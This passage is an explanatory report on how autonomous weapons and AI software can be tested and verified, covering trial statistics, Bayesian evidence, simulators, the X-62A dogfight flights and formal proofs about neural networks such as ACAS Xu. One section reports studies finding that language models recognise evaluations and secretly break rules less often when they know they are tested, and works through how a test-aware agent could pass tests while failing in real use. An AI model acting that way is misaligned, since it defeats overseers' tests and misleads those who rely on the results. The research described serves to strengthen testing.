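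Tests have to include the same conditions as actual use, in the same proportions. At the four bases mentioned earlier, with three seasons and five crews, there are 60 combinations of conditions, and the gun might fail every time in one of them and never in the others. If the combinations are equally common, its average failure rate is 1.7%, below the limit of one in 20, and it has a 37% chance of passing 59 trials drawn at random. It could then be certified even though it would always fail for the crew in the bad combination. Testing each combination separately to the same standard takes 3,540 trials.

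An enemy breaks this assumption on purpose. Suppose that the gun loses sight of drones that fly just above a line of trees, and that only one drone in 2,000 takes that path by chance. The gun would have a 22% chance of passing 2,995 random trials, and its true failure rate on the range would be below one in 1,000. Once the enemy discovers the weakness, it will send every drone in just above the trees, and the gun will miss them all. Bridge builders can test a bridge with heavier loads than it will carry and leave a margin, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. Testers therefore can't cover everything an enemy might try by making the trials harsher. They should hire people to look for weaknesses, but a search that finds none doesn't yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how the enemy's search will differ.

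The remaining assumption, that the software stays the same during testing, fails when the software is updated. If testers can fly 30 drones a day, 2,995 trials take about 100 days, so with a new version every month they never finish testing any of them. Even a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. A strict tester would therefore start again after every change. That seems wasteful when the change is small, but avoiding the waste requires some way to count evidence from earlier versions.

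### What earlier evidence is worth in trials

The formula for trials without a failure gives the same answer for a gun that engineers have analysed for years as for one they know nothing about. Bayesian statistics lets testers use what they already know. Before the test, they state their beliefs about the failure rate as probabilities, and they then use a fixed rule to raise or lower those probabilities based on the results.

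The beliefs are hard to state because the rule requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply that much detail. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve, but when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on that curve, including parts nobody meant as a claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version of conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the gun fails at most once in 10,000 engagements". Many curves fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

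For a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, the worst curve is simple. It puts a probability of 90% on a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 and the other 10% on a rate just above one in 1,000, because a gun that barely misses the standard is the hardest kind of bad gun to catch. After n trials without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

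which reaches 95% after about 830 trials. The earlier evidence has saved more than 2,000 trials, though the comparison is rough because this 95% really is a probability that the claim is true. If the assessor starts with even odds, the method requires about 3,270 trials, slightly more than the ordinary formula, and if he or she starts at 10%, about 5,710. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern around Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles: 69 million for an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million for one who is 10% confident.

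The saving depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, met their target. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If all n earlier products succeeded, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a manufacturer needs eight earlier guns that all met the one-in-10,000 target. Showing that takes about 30,000 engagements without a failure for each gun, or about 240,000 for all eight. A company that has had radar-guided guns in service for decades might have such records, but a company making its first drone with a learned component will not.

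However long the test runs, the method cannot support a claim stronger than the one the assessor began with, which in this example is one failure in 10,000. A single failure can also erase the reduction in testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death on the road, even an assessor who began with 90% confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about four deaths per billion miles. A common Bayesian method that treats all rates as equally likely at first would need 1.15 billion.

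They also calculated how much old evidence still counts after an update. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to establish that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs another 19 million, and one who is only 80% sure needs another 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the original confidence in the design applied to that version alone. The same numbers apply to moving the car to a new city. Small, well-understood changes to a weapon likewise preserve most of the evidence, but a weapon with a retrained component or one moved to an unfamiliar front may need more testing than the original did.

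### Smaller promises and worse alternatives

Testers can also claim reliability for a shorter period. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of no failures in the next t trials at t₀/(t₀ + t) after t₀ successful ones, if there is no earlier evidence. A 95% chance that the next 50 engagements go well therefore requires 950 successful ones. Salako and Muhammad describe work that applies this idea to driverless cars, in which a company deploys a few, claims safety only for a limited period, and extends the claim as experience accumulates. A base could do the same with its drone gun. The approach helps much less with fast systems, because software that makes 1,000 decisions a day must first make 19,000 correct ones to have the same 95% chance of a day without errors. Simulated trials could supply that many if they resemble real ones closely enough.

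Sometimes a high failure rate is acceptable because the alternative is worse. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a proposed surgical robot, which could reduce risk even if it were only moderately dependable, because human surgeons make mistakes too. The same is true of a ship under missile attack. If its crew can't react in time, a gun that stops 19 missiles out of 20 is far better than no gun, and 59 trials are enough to support that figure. This takes far fewer trials than the comparison with drivers because the tester doesn't have to distinguish the gun from a human crew that performs almost equally well.

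Designers can also make a system depend less on its software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed higher reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, a hundredth of the number needed for one in a million.

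The argument that having no gun would be worse is weaker for unintended engagements. A missile that the gun misses would have hit an undefended ship anyway, but a helicopter that the gun shoots down would otherwise have landed safely. The people in the helicopter may gain nothing from the gun, and in civil airspace nobody will have asked them whether they accept the risk. An official could still decide that protecting the ship justifies a risk to them of one in 1,000, but the 2,995 trials behind that figure show only how large the risk might be, and they apply only to pilots who fly as the test pilots did.

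## What simulation adds and how far it can be trusted

A simulator can run in minutes the 2,995 engagements that would take a test range about 100 days. It can also stage events that would be too dangerous on a range, such as an airliner crossing the gun's sector during an attack. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes simulators that examine a system's software over trillions of scenarios, but it recommends that simulation complement live tests rather than replace them, because methods that cover so many cases have to simplify each one.

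### Choosing what to simulate

Suppose testers describe each engagement of the drone gun by ten factors, as in the earlier example of a ship's defences, but allow only five values for each. That gives 5^10 = 9,765,625 engagements, which would take about 890 years to fly. A simulator could run them all, but five values per factor is coarse, and real engagements have more than ten factors. With twenty factors there are about 95 trillion combinations, and a computer simulating a million engagements a second would need three years to run them.

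Testers therefore choose their cases by design. Many faults need only two conditions to coincide, such as heavy rain and a slow drone. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to try. Every run includes 45 of them at once, and statisticians have published a table of 50 runs in which each pair appears exactly twice. Fifty well-chosen engagements will therefore expose any fault that two values always trigger. They are much less likely to expose faults that need more conditions to coincide:

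| Values that must coincide to cause a failure | Possible combinations | Most that 50 runs can include |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 1,125 (all) |
| 3 | 15,000 | 6,000 (40%) |
| 4 | 131,250 | 10,500 (8%) |

The next step is to look for failures on purpose. A search program can take a run in which the gun nearly missed, change the drone's height or course a little, and keep whichever change makes the result worse. Other tools examine the source code for inputs that would lead to an unacceptable decision. Such searches find faults quickly, but they don't measure how common the faults are. If a search finds 40 failures in 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the gun's failure rate is 4%, because the search favours conditions in which the gun is likely to fail.

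Testers confirm a sample of the simulation results in live tests. The Department of Defense recommends starting with large, cheap batches of simulations of single components, such as a target detector and its camera. Testers use the results to pick conditions near the limit of what the component can do, because they learn little from cases where it is certain to fail or succeed. They test those conditions on more accurate simulators and finally on the range. If the results disagree, they look for the mistaken assumption in the simulation, correct it and repeat the earlier batch before adding more components. It seems wise to spend some live flights on conditions that look easy in simulation, since the simulator could be seriously wrong about them.

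### How testers check a simulator

To validate a simulator, testers run live engagements, repeat them in simulation and compare the results. The averages may match even if the simulator is wrong. If the simulated gun always opens fire at 1,500 metres, but the real one opens fire anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000, the simulation will leave out the cases in which the gun fires too late. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to compare the spread of results as well, and to look for patterns in the errors, such as a simulator that is wrong mainly in rain. It also warns against overfitting. Engineers can adjust a simulator until it reproduces every flight they have data on, so a fair check needs other flights.

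A manufacturer that builds both the weapon and the simulator may make the same mistake in each, which is one reason the Department of Defense prefers government-owned simulators. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the department supply testers and contractors with common, validated tools.

Even a perfect record in these comparisons supports only a limited claim. Suppose the simulator gives the right outcome for 59 live engagements out of 59. By the formula for trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the simulator is wrong about at most one engagement in 20, provided the 59 are a fair sample of use. Suppose the gun then fails in only ten of a million simulated engagements. Its real failure rate could still be about 5%, and another million simulated runs would not reduce that figure, because every engagement the simulator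 gets wrong might be a failure.

Engineers have more reason to trust a simulator in untested conditions when they understand why it is right. A shell obeys known equations, so a simulator that predicts its flight correctly at 500 and 1,500 metres can probably be trusted at 1,000. A learned component may offer no such reason. If a vision system recognises a drone against a clear sky and against thick cloud, testers can't assume that it will recognise the drone against thin cloud. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, for reasons including their sensitivity to small changes in input, the opacity of some models and their complex dependence on training data.

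### Sensors, interference and deception

The quickest way to simulate the drone gun is to leave out its radar and camera and give the software each drone's exact position, but this removes a part of the system that often goes wrong. To include the sensors, engineers have to compute how rain, glare or a flock of gulls would appear in that camera's images. More accurate images take more money and computing time, and the software may still react to some detail in real images that the artificial ones lack.

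*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists ways an aircraft's sensors can fail in combat. Warning receivers report threats that do not exist, radars give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and infrared cameras lose targets that have too little contrast with the sky. An aircraft that loses satellite navigation has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the error is about 500 metres after 20 minutes. Search, an Air Force test pilot, adds that a sensor's performance changes with its hardware and software, so a fixed simulation of it soon goes out of date.

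Engineers can simulate jamming that they have measured, but an enemy may keep its best jammers switched off until a war. Deception is even harder to simulate because a simulated enemy uses only the tricks that someone has programmed. CNAS suggests that the armed forces share their models of enemy threats, which would save work and make results easier to compare. But if the shared model left out a decoy that the enemy later used, every weapon tested against that model would have the same weakness.

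### The X-62A flights

Much of the public evidence on moving learned software from simulation to a combat aircraft comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the American military research agency DARPA began in 2019. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") tries actions and receives points for good results. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents learned to dogfight through "billions" of simulations.

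The agents won all five simulated dogfights against human pilots (Defense News, 2024). But they had not yet learned the safety rules that pilots follow in training, or how to avoid overloading the aircraft. Some of their winning manoeuvres might have broken a real F-16, so the developers added structural limits before any agent flew outside the simulator.

The test aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it and it can imitate other aircraft. Pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time. Shield AI, one of the contractors, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that to pass, its agents had to win more than 90% of the matches they began on the attack and die in fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive. They also had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The company tested them in simulation, then on real aircraft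 hardware, and finally in supervised flight.

Agents from four teams first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. The program team had planned to fly smaller aircraft first but skipped that phase, which saved a year or more. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, without giving their size. Shield AI says pilots noticed in early flights that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training.

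In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights, and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over a total of 21 test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but DefenseScoop (2024) dates them from December 2022 to September 2023, which fits the official account better.

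The flights showed that a learned agent can fly a fighter through close manoeuvres, under supervision, without the crew having to step in. Officials withheld the number of wins and losses, so outsiders cannot judge from the flights how well the agent fights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely.

The flights also don't yield a useful failure rate. The software changed by an average of about 5,000 lines per flight, and the crew switched between several agents, so the 21 flights were not repeated trials of one system. Even if they had been, 21 flights without a takeover would show only, at 95% confidence, that pilots need to take over in at most about 13% of flights. Correcting software quickly is a sensible way to develop an agent, but the final version has flown very little.

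The trials also left out most sensor problems. Search explains that the X-62A's agents received the opponent's data directly, in what may be fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits per second. The tests did not include a contested environment or an opponent that withheld its data. The agents therefore had to decide how to fly against an aircraft whose position they knew, without having to find or identify it.

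### Uncrewed combat aircraft and other flights since 2025

Later tests have narrowed some of these gaps. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent, Centaur, fly a Gripen E fighter on three test flights. Defense News (2025) reported that Centaur manoeuvred at long range and recommended when the pilot should fire. On the third flight it faced a real Gripen D, which it tracked using sensor data, according to a company statement quoted by Breaking Defense. That goes beyond what the X-62A's agents had to do, although three flights are too few to show how often the tracking fails.

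The same year, students at the American test pilot school and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles, in a project called Have Remy. According to Aerospace America, they varied the simulations at random, hoping the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range the agents had practised. The best of several dozen agents moved on to more realistic simulations, and at least five of them flew the X-62A in about six flights. They mostly did what the pilots expected. To turn left, however, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

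Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer", in a statement quoted by The Aviationist (2026). The participants agreed that the agents had transferred successfully to a real aircraft, but the missiles were simulated. If the simulated missile turned more slowly than a real one, an agent could evade it on every test flight and still fail to evade a real one, killing its crew. The project's more useful product for verifiers may be its monitoring software, which measures how closely an agent in flight reproduces its simulated behaviour and so would show where the simulator is wrong.

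The U.S. Air Force is also testing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, that will fly alongside fighters. By February 2026, one of them, the YFQ-44A, was carrying inert missiles to check its structure and handling. In July it fired an inert missile at a target that existed only as data. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a person decided on the release, and that the Air Force says this will always be the case. A general said the shot let the programme validate its digital models "with actual data". On 1 December, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that a rival aircraft, the YFQ-42A, had fired from its internal weapons bay at another digital target.

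These shots are good evidence about whether a missile leaves the aircraft safely and whether the data link works, but they are little evidence about recognising targets, because there were no targets in the sky. The Air Force had awarded production contracts for both aircraft in June, before either had fired a missile. Later that summer, its operational testers collected data while crews refuelled, loaded and relaunched the YFQ-44A at a base in Nevada, according to *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026). In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described plans to fly the new jets with crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. Such exercises can test how the aircraft work with people, which simulators represent poorly.

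### Language models that recognise a test

Software agents built on large language models create a different problem, because they may behave differently when a task looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a concern for anyone testing agents for a military headquarters.

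Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, also from 2025, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, less often when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. Neither team tested a weapon or a military planning system, and newer models may differ, but both results weaken the assumption that an agent behaves in use as it did in the test.

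An agent that recognises tests could pass them even if it fails too often in real tasks. Normally, 299 tests without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that an agent fails at most once in 100 tasks. But an agent that fails once in 100 real tasks, recognises 90% of tests and never fails the ones it recognises would fail only once in 1,000 tests. It would have a 74% chance of passing all 299. If it recognised every test, it would pass any number of them. Testers can't simply correct for this because they don't know what share of tests the agent recognises, or how much its behaviour changes when it does.

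The drone gun doesn't have this problem, since its fixed rules cannot distinguish a test from an attack. A learned image classifier cannot reason about being in a test either, but it can still do better on simulated images than on real ones, so its test results can also overstate its real performance. The Department of Defense has left the testing of generative AI, including agents, to later editions of its AI guidebook. Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise test tasks by building them from records of real work or mixing them into a headquarters' daily traffic. That works for supply plans and routine reports, but in peacetime there are no records of the strikes an agent would propose in the next war.

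## What can be proved about a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given region, whereas tests and simulations check inputs one at a time. For the ship's gun with fixed rules, an engineer could write such a proof by reading the code. A neural network has no rules to read, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights set by training. But the network is still a known sequence of arithmetic steps, which software can analyse.

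The engineer writes the property as a region of inputs, such as "the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away", and a condition on the output, such as "the advice is to turn". A verification tool then looks for an input in the region that breaks the condition. It may find one, called a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. It may also prove that none exists, or run out of time without settling the question.

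### A proof worked by hand

Most of these tools were designed for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Here is a network with two inputs, two units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a gun fires if y exceeds 1.5. The engineer wants to prove that no inputs in this range make the gun fire.

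The simplest method passes ranges through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The second sum lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range extends above 1.5, so the method does not prove that the output stays within that limit.

The bounds are correct but loose. For h₁ to equal 2, both inputs must be 1, and then h₂ is 1 rather than 0. The method lost this connection when it reduced each unit to a range. In a network with many layers, each layer's loose ranges feed into the next, so the ranges usually get looser.

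A tool can recover the connection by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, then h₂ is zero and y equals h₁, which is at most 1. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1. In both cases y is at most 1, so the gun never fires. The first unit needs no split because its sum is never negative in this region. If the engineer had set the firing threshold at 0.9, the tool would have found a counterexample, such as x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, where y is 1.

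Splitting gives exact answers, but n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Tools therefore also carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Since max(0, z) is never less than z, h₂ is at least x₁ + x₂ − 1, so y is at most 1. This bound is exact here, but bounds found this way are often looser than necessary in larger networks. A tool that relies on them alone is called "incomplete" because it may fail to reach an answer. A "complete" tool keeps splitting until it has one, which takes exponential time in the worst case, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains.

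### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Like the drone gun, it reads a few measurements and has to respond quickly, though it isn't a weapon. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these prototype networks.

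Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees a second) and strong left and right turns (3 degrees a second). The system advises the option with the lowest score. It has a separate network for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is set to one of nine values. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

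Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended in failure, the formula for trials without a failure would support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most one in 500,000 similar encounters would end in failure.

Splitting on all 300 units would create about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The Reluplex tool avoids most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It begins with trial values that may break the rule for some units, repairs those units one by one, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it goes, and Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds settled all the others.

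They checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
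| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | No result |
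| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and five timeouts. The computing took about ten days, not counting the timeouts. Each proof covers infinitely many encounters, but only those inside its region. Property 3, for example, covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with minimum speeds for both aircraft.

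The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so the team would have to repeat any proofs about that network.

Property 2 failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The team may well be right, but the tool could show only that the networks violated the property. People had to decide whether the networks or the property was wrong, and they did so after seeing the result, which is a weaker safeguard than agreeing on the property beforehand.

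Katz and colleagues also tested five inputs to one network for local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the advice the same. For one input, the proof took six seconds when each value could change by up to 0.01, and four hours when each could change by up to 0.1. For another input, the tool found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice.

Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The team monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never affected an answer. The properties also cover only the network's advice, so showing that an aircraft following it avoids a collision would require a further proof about how both aircraft move.

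### What the tools could handle by 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the 13 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. These problems included the five on which Reluplex had timed out. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, since the leading tools run on graphics processors.

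The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with splitting. Its results on five sets of problems show how uneven progress has been:

| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Gives the required advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million weights | Keeps its label when some or all pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | Still finds the object when the image changes slightly | 66 | 0 | 6 |
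| Two small vision transformers | Keep their label when pixels change by one brightness step in 255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign recognisers | Keep their label when pixels change by 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights each, but their arithmetic is more complicated than that of a ReLU network, and the problem setters had removed the easy problems. Some problems for the large classifier changed only one pixel. The traffic-sign results also show that a network can score well on tests without being robust. Two of those networks recognise more than 95% of German signs in ordinary tests, but in 36 of 45 problems the tool found a small change that produced a wrong label.

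Verification tools have bugs too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, on networks built to contain counterexamples that are hard to find. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. But those problems are a poor test of whether a claimed proof is correct, because their makers had removed most images with counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An official relying on a proof would want a second, simpler program to check it. The organisers' longer-term goals include requiring proofs that can be checked this way.

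Engineers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this tends to make the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. When the proof had to allow for changes of two brightness steps, one network labelled 84% of the photographs correctly, and the verification tool could prove the label robust for 66%. For eight steps, the figures fell to 57% and 35%, and a weapon that misidentified 43% of what it saw would be useless even if its robustness were proved.

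### What theory rules out

For any non-trivial question about what programs compute, no single method gives the right answer for every possible program. This is Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. People can still prove things about a particular program, as in the example of the ship's gun, so the theorem is not evidence that nobody can verify AI, although critics sometimes cite it that way.

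It also doesn't apply to the networks described so far, which always finish after a fixed number of steps. Each ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs zero, so a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of these two states. Within each combination the network is a linear formula, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that questions about linear networks reduce to linear programming problems, which computers can solve efficiently. Given enough time, a computer can therefore always determine whether a property made of linear conditions holds.

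The amount of time is the difficulty. Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but a method that quickly found one in every network that has one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each clause of the puzzle requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

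1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one statement is true and 0 when none is, so a single ReLU can represent a clause. The network then adds up the clauses, and its output reaches the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies all of them. A fast tool for every network would therefore be a fast solver for every such puzzle.

The problem remains as hard even for networks with just one layer, according to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies a bound that an earlier proof had left out. Networks with a single input and layers only four units wide are no easier, according to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026). *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that the problem is also no easier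 when numbers are stored with limited precision, as they are on real computers.

These results all concern the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks belong to the same hard class, but engineers can now use tools to answer each question about them in under two minutes. For a particular weapon, then, the practical limit is the amount of computation, which engineers can often reduce by keeping the network small and the region narrow.

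Some questions about a network become undecidable, meaning that no method can always answer them, when its output feeds back into its input with no limit on the number of steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves this even for layers four units wide. Limiting the steps makes the questions decidable again, but answering them may still take too much computation to be practical. If the drone gun makes ten decisions a second, its two-hour automatic mode contains 72,000 steps.

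Engineers do not need to follow every step if they can prove that one step from any safe state leads to another safe state. A system that starts in a safe state then stays safe for any number of steps. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, for controllers whose situation is described by two to six numbers, and three tools solved them all. Half the answers were counterexamples rather than proofs. The proofs assume that the equations for the machine's motion are correct.

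### No formal description of a civilian

The larger problem for weapons is writing down the property to be proved, and faster computers wouldn't solve it. The ACAS Xu inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities. A camera image is also a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. To prove that a gun never fires at a civilian, someone would have to state which of these lists show a civilian, and nobody knows how to do that.

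Car makers have the same difficulty with pedestrians. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls it the grounding problem. An engineer might define a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs, but then has to define a leg in pixels, which is no easier. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that the task is circular, because if a method could count and locate the pedestrians in any image without a mistake, the car could use it instead of the network.

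"Civilian" is even harder, because a person's legal status can depend on facts that no image can show, such as what the man in farm clothes intends to do with the battery.

*CAMUS* proposes a partial solution in which a simulator supplies the definition. A pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when asked for one, and the tool examines the simulator and the network together. The 2026 competition included a small version of this idea, in which one network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools settled 20 of 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12. However, the pictures were at most 64 pixels wide, and a proof of this kind covers only what the simulator can draw. If the simulator never draws a farmer carrying a long tool over his shoulder, the proof does not show how the gun would respond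 to one.

Engineers can also write formal requirements for a network's output without defining what should be in the image. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing how it classified her and so could not predict her path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the crash to argue for precise rules about such outputs. A rule that an object must keep the same label from one frame to the next could expose this kind of fault in recorded data, but software that labelled a civilian as a fighter in every frame would also satisfy it.

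### How far the available proofs reach

Defenders of formal verification can reply that a weapon contains more than its image recogniser. In the drone gun, a small module might use an object's speed, distance and direction, and whether a friendly transponder has replied, to decide whether to fire. Even if this module were a neural network, it would be about as simple as ACAS Xu. Engineers could probably prove that it never orders a shot outside the 90-degree sector or at an object whose transponder reply the module has received.

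Such a proof would be valuable because it could rule out one cause of shots at friendly aircraft, while trials can hardly show that the gun shoots at no more than one in a million of them. Testers would still have to find out how often transponders fail, how often jamming hides a reply, and how often a friendly aircraft carries no transponder. If one aircraft in 1,000 has a faulty transponder, the proof does not cover that aircraft, and the one-in-a-million claim remains unproven.

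Tools can also prove robustness for the image recogniser itself. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) explains that research has concentrated on properties like this because they don't require anyone to describe a set of images. The engineer starts from one photograph and proves that every slightly altered copy receives the same label. For the transformers in the competition, whose images contain 3,072 numbers, a change of up to one brightness step in each allows as many as 3³⁰⁷² copies, far too many to test. Such a proof shows that neither an attack nor sensor noise can alter the photograph's label through changes this small.

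However, all these copies would look like the same photograph to a person. The proof also doesn't show that the label is right. A network that labels every image "hostile drone" is perfectly robust. If a recogniser mistakes a helicopter for a drone, a robustness proof shows only that it would make the same mistake with slightly different pixels.

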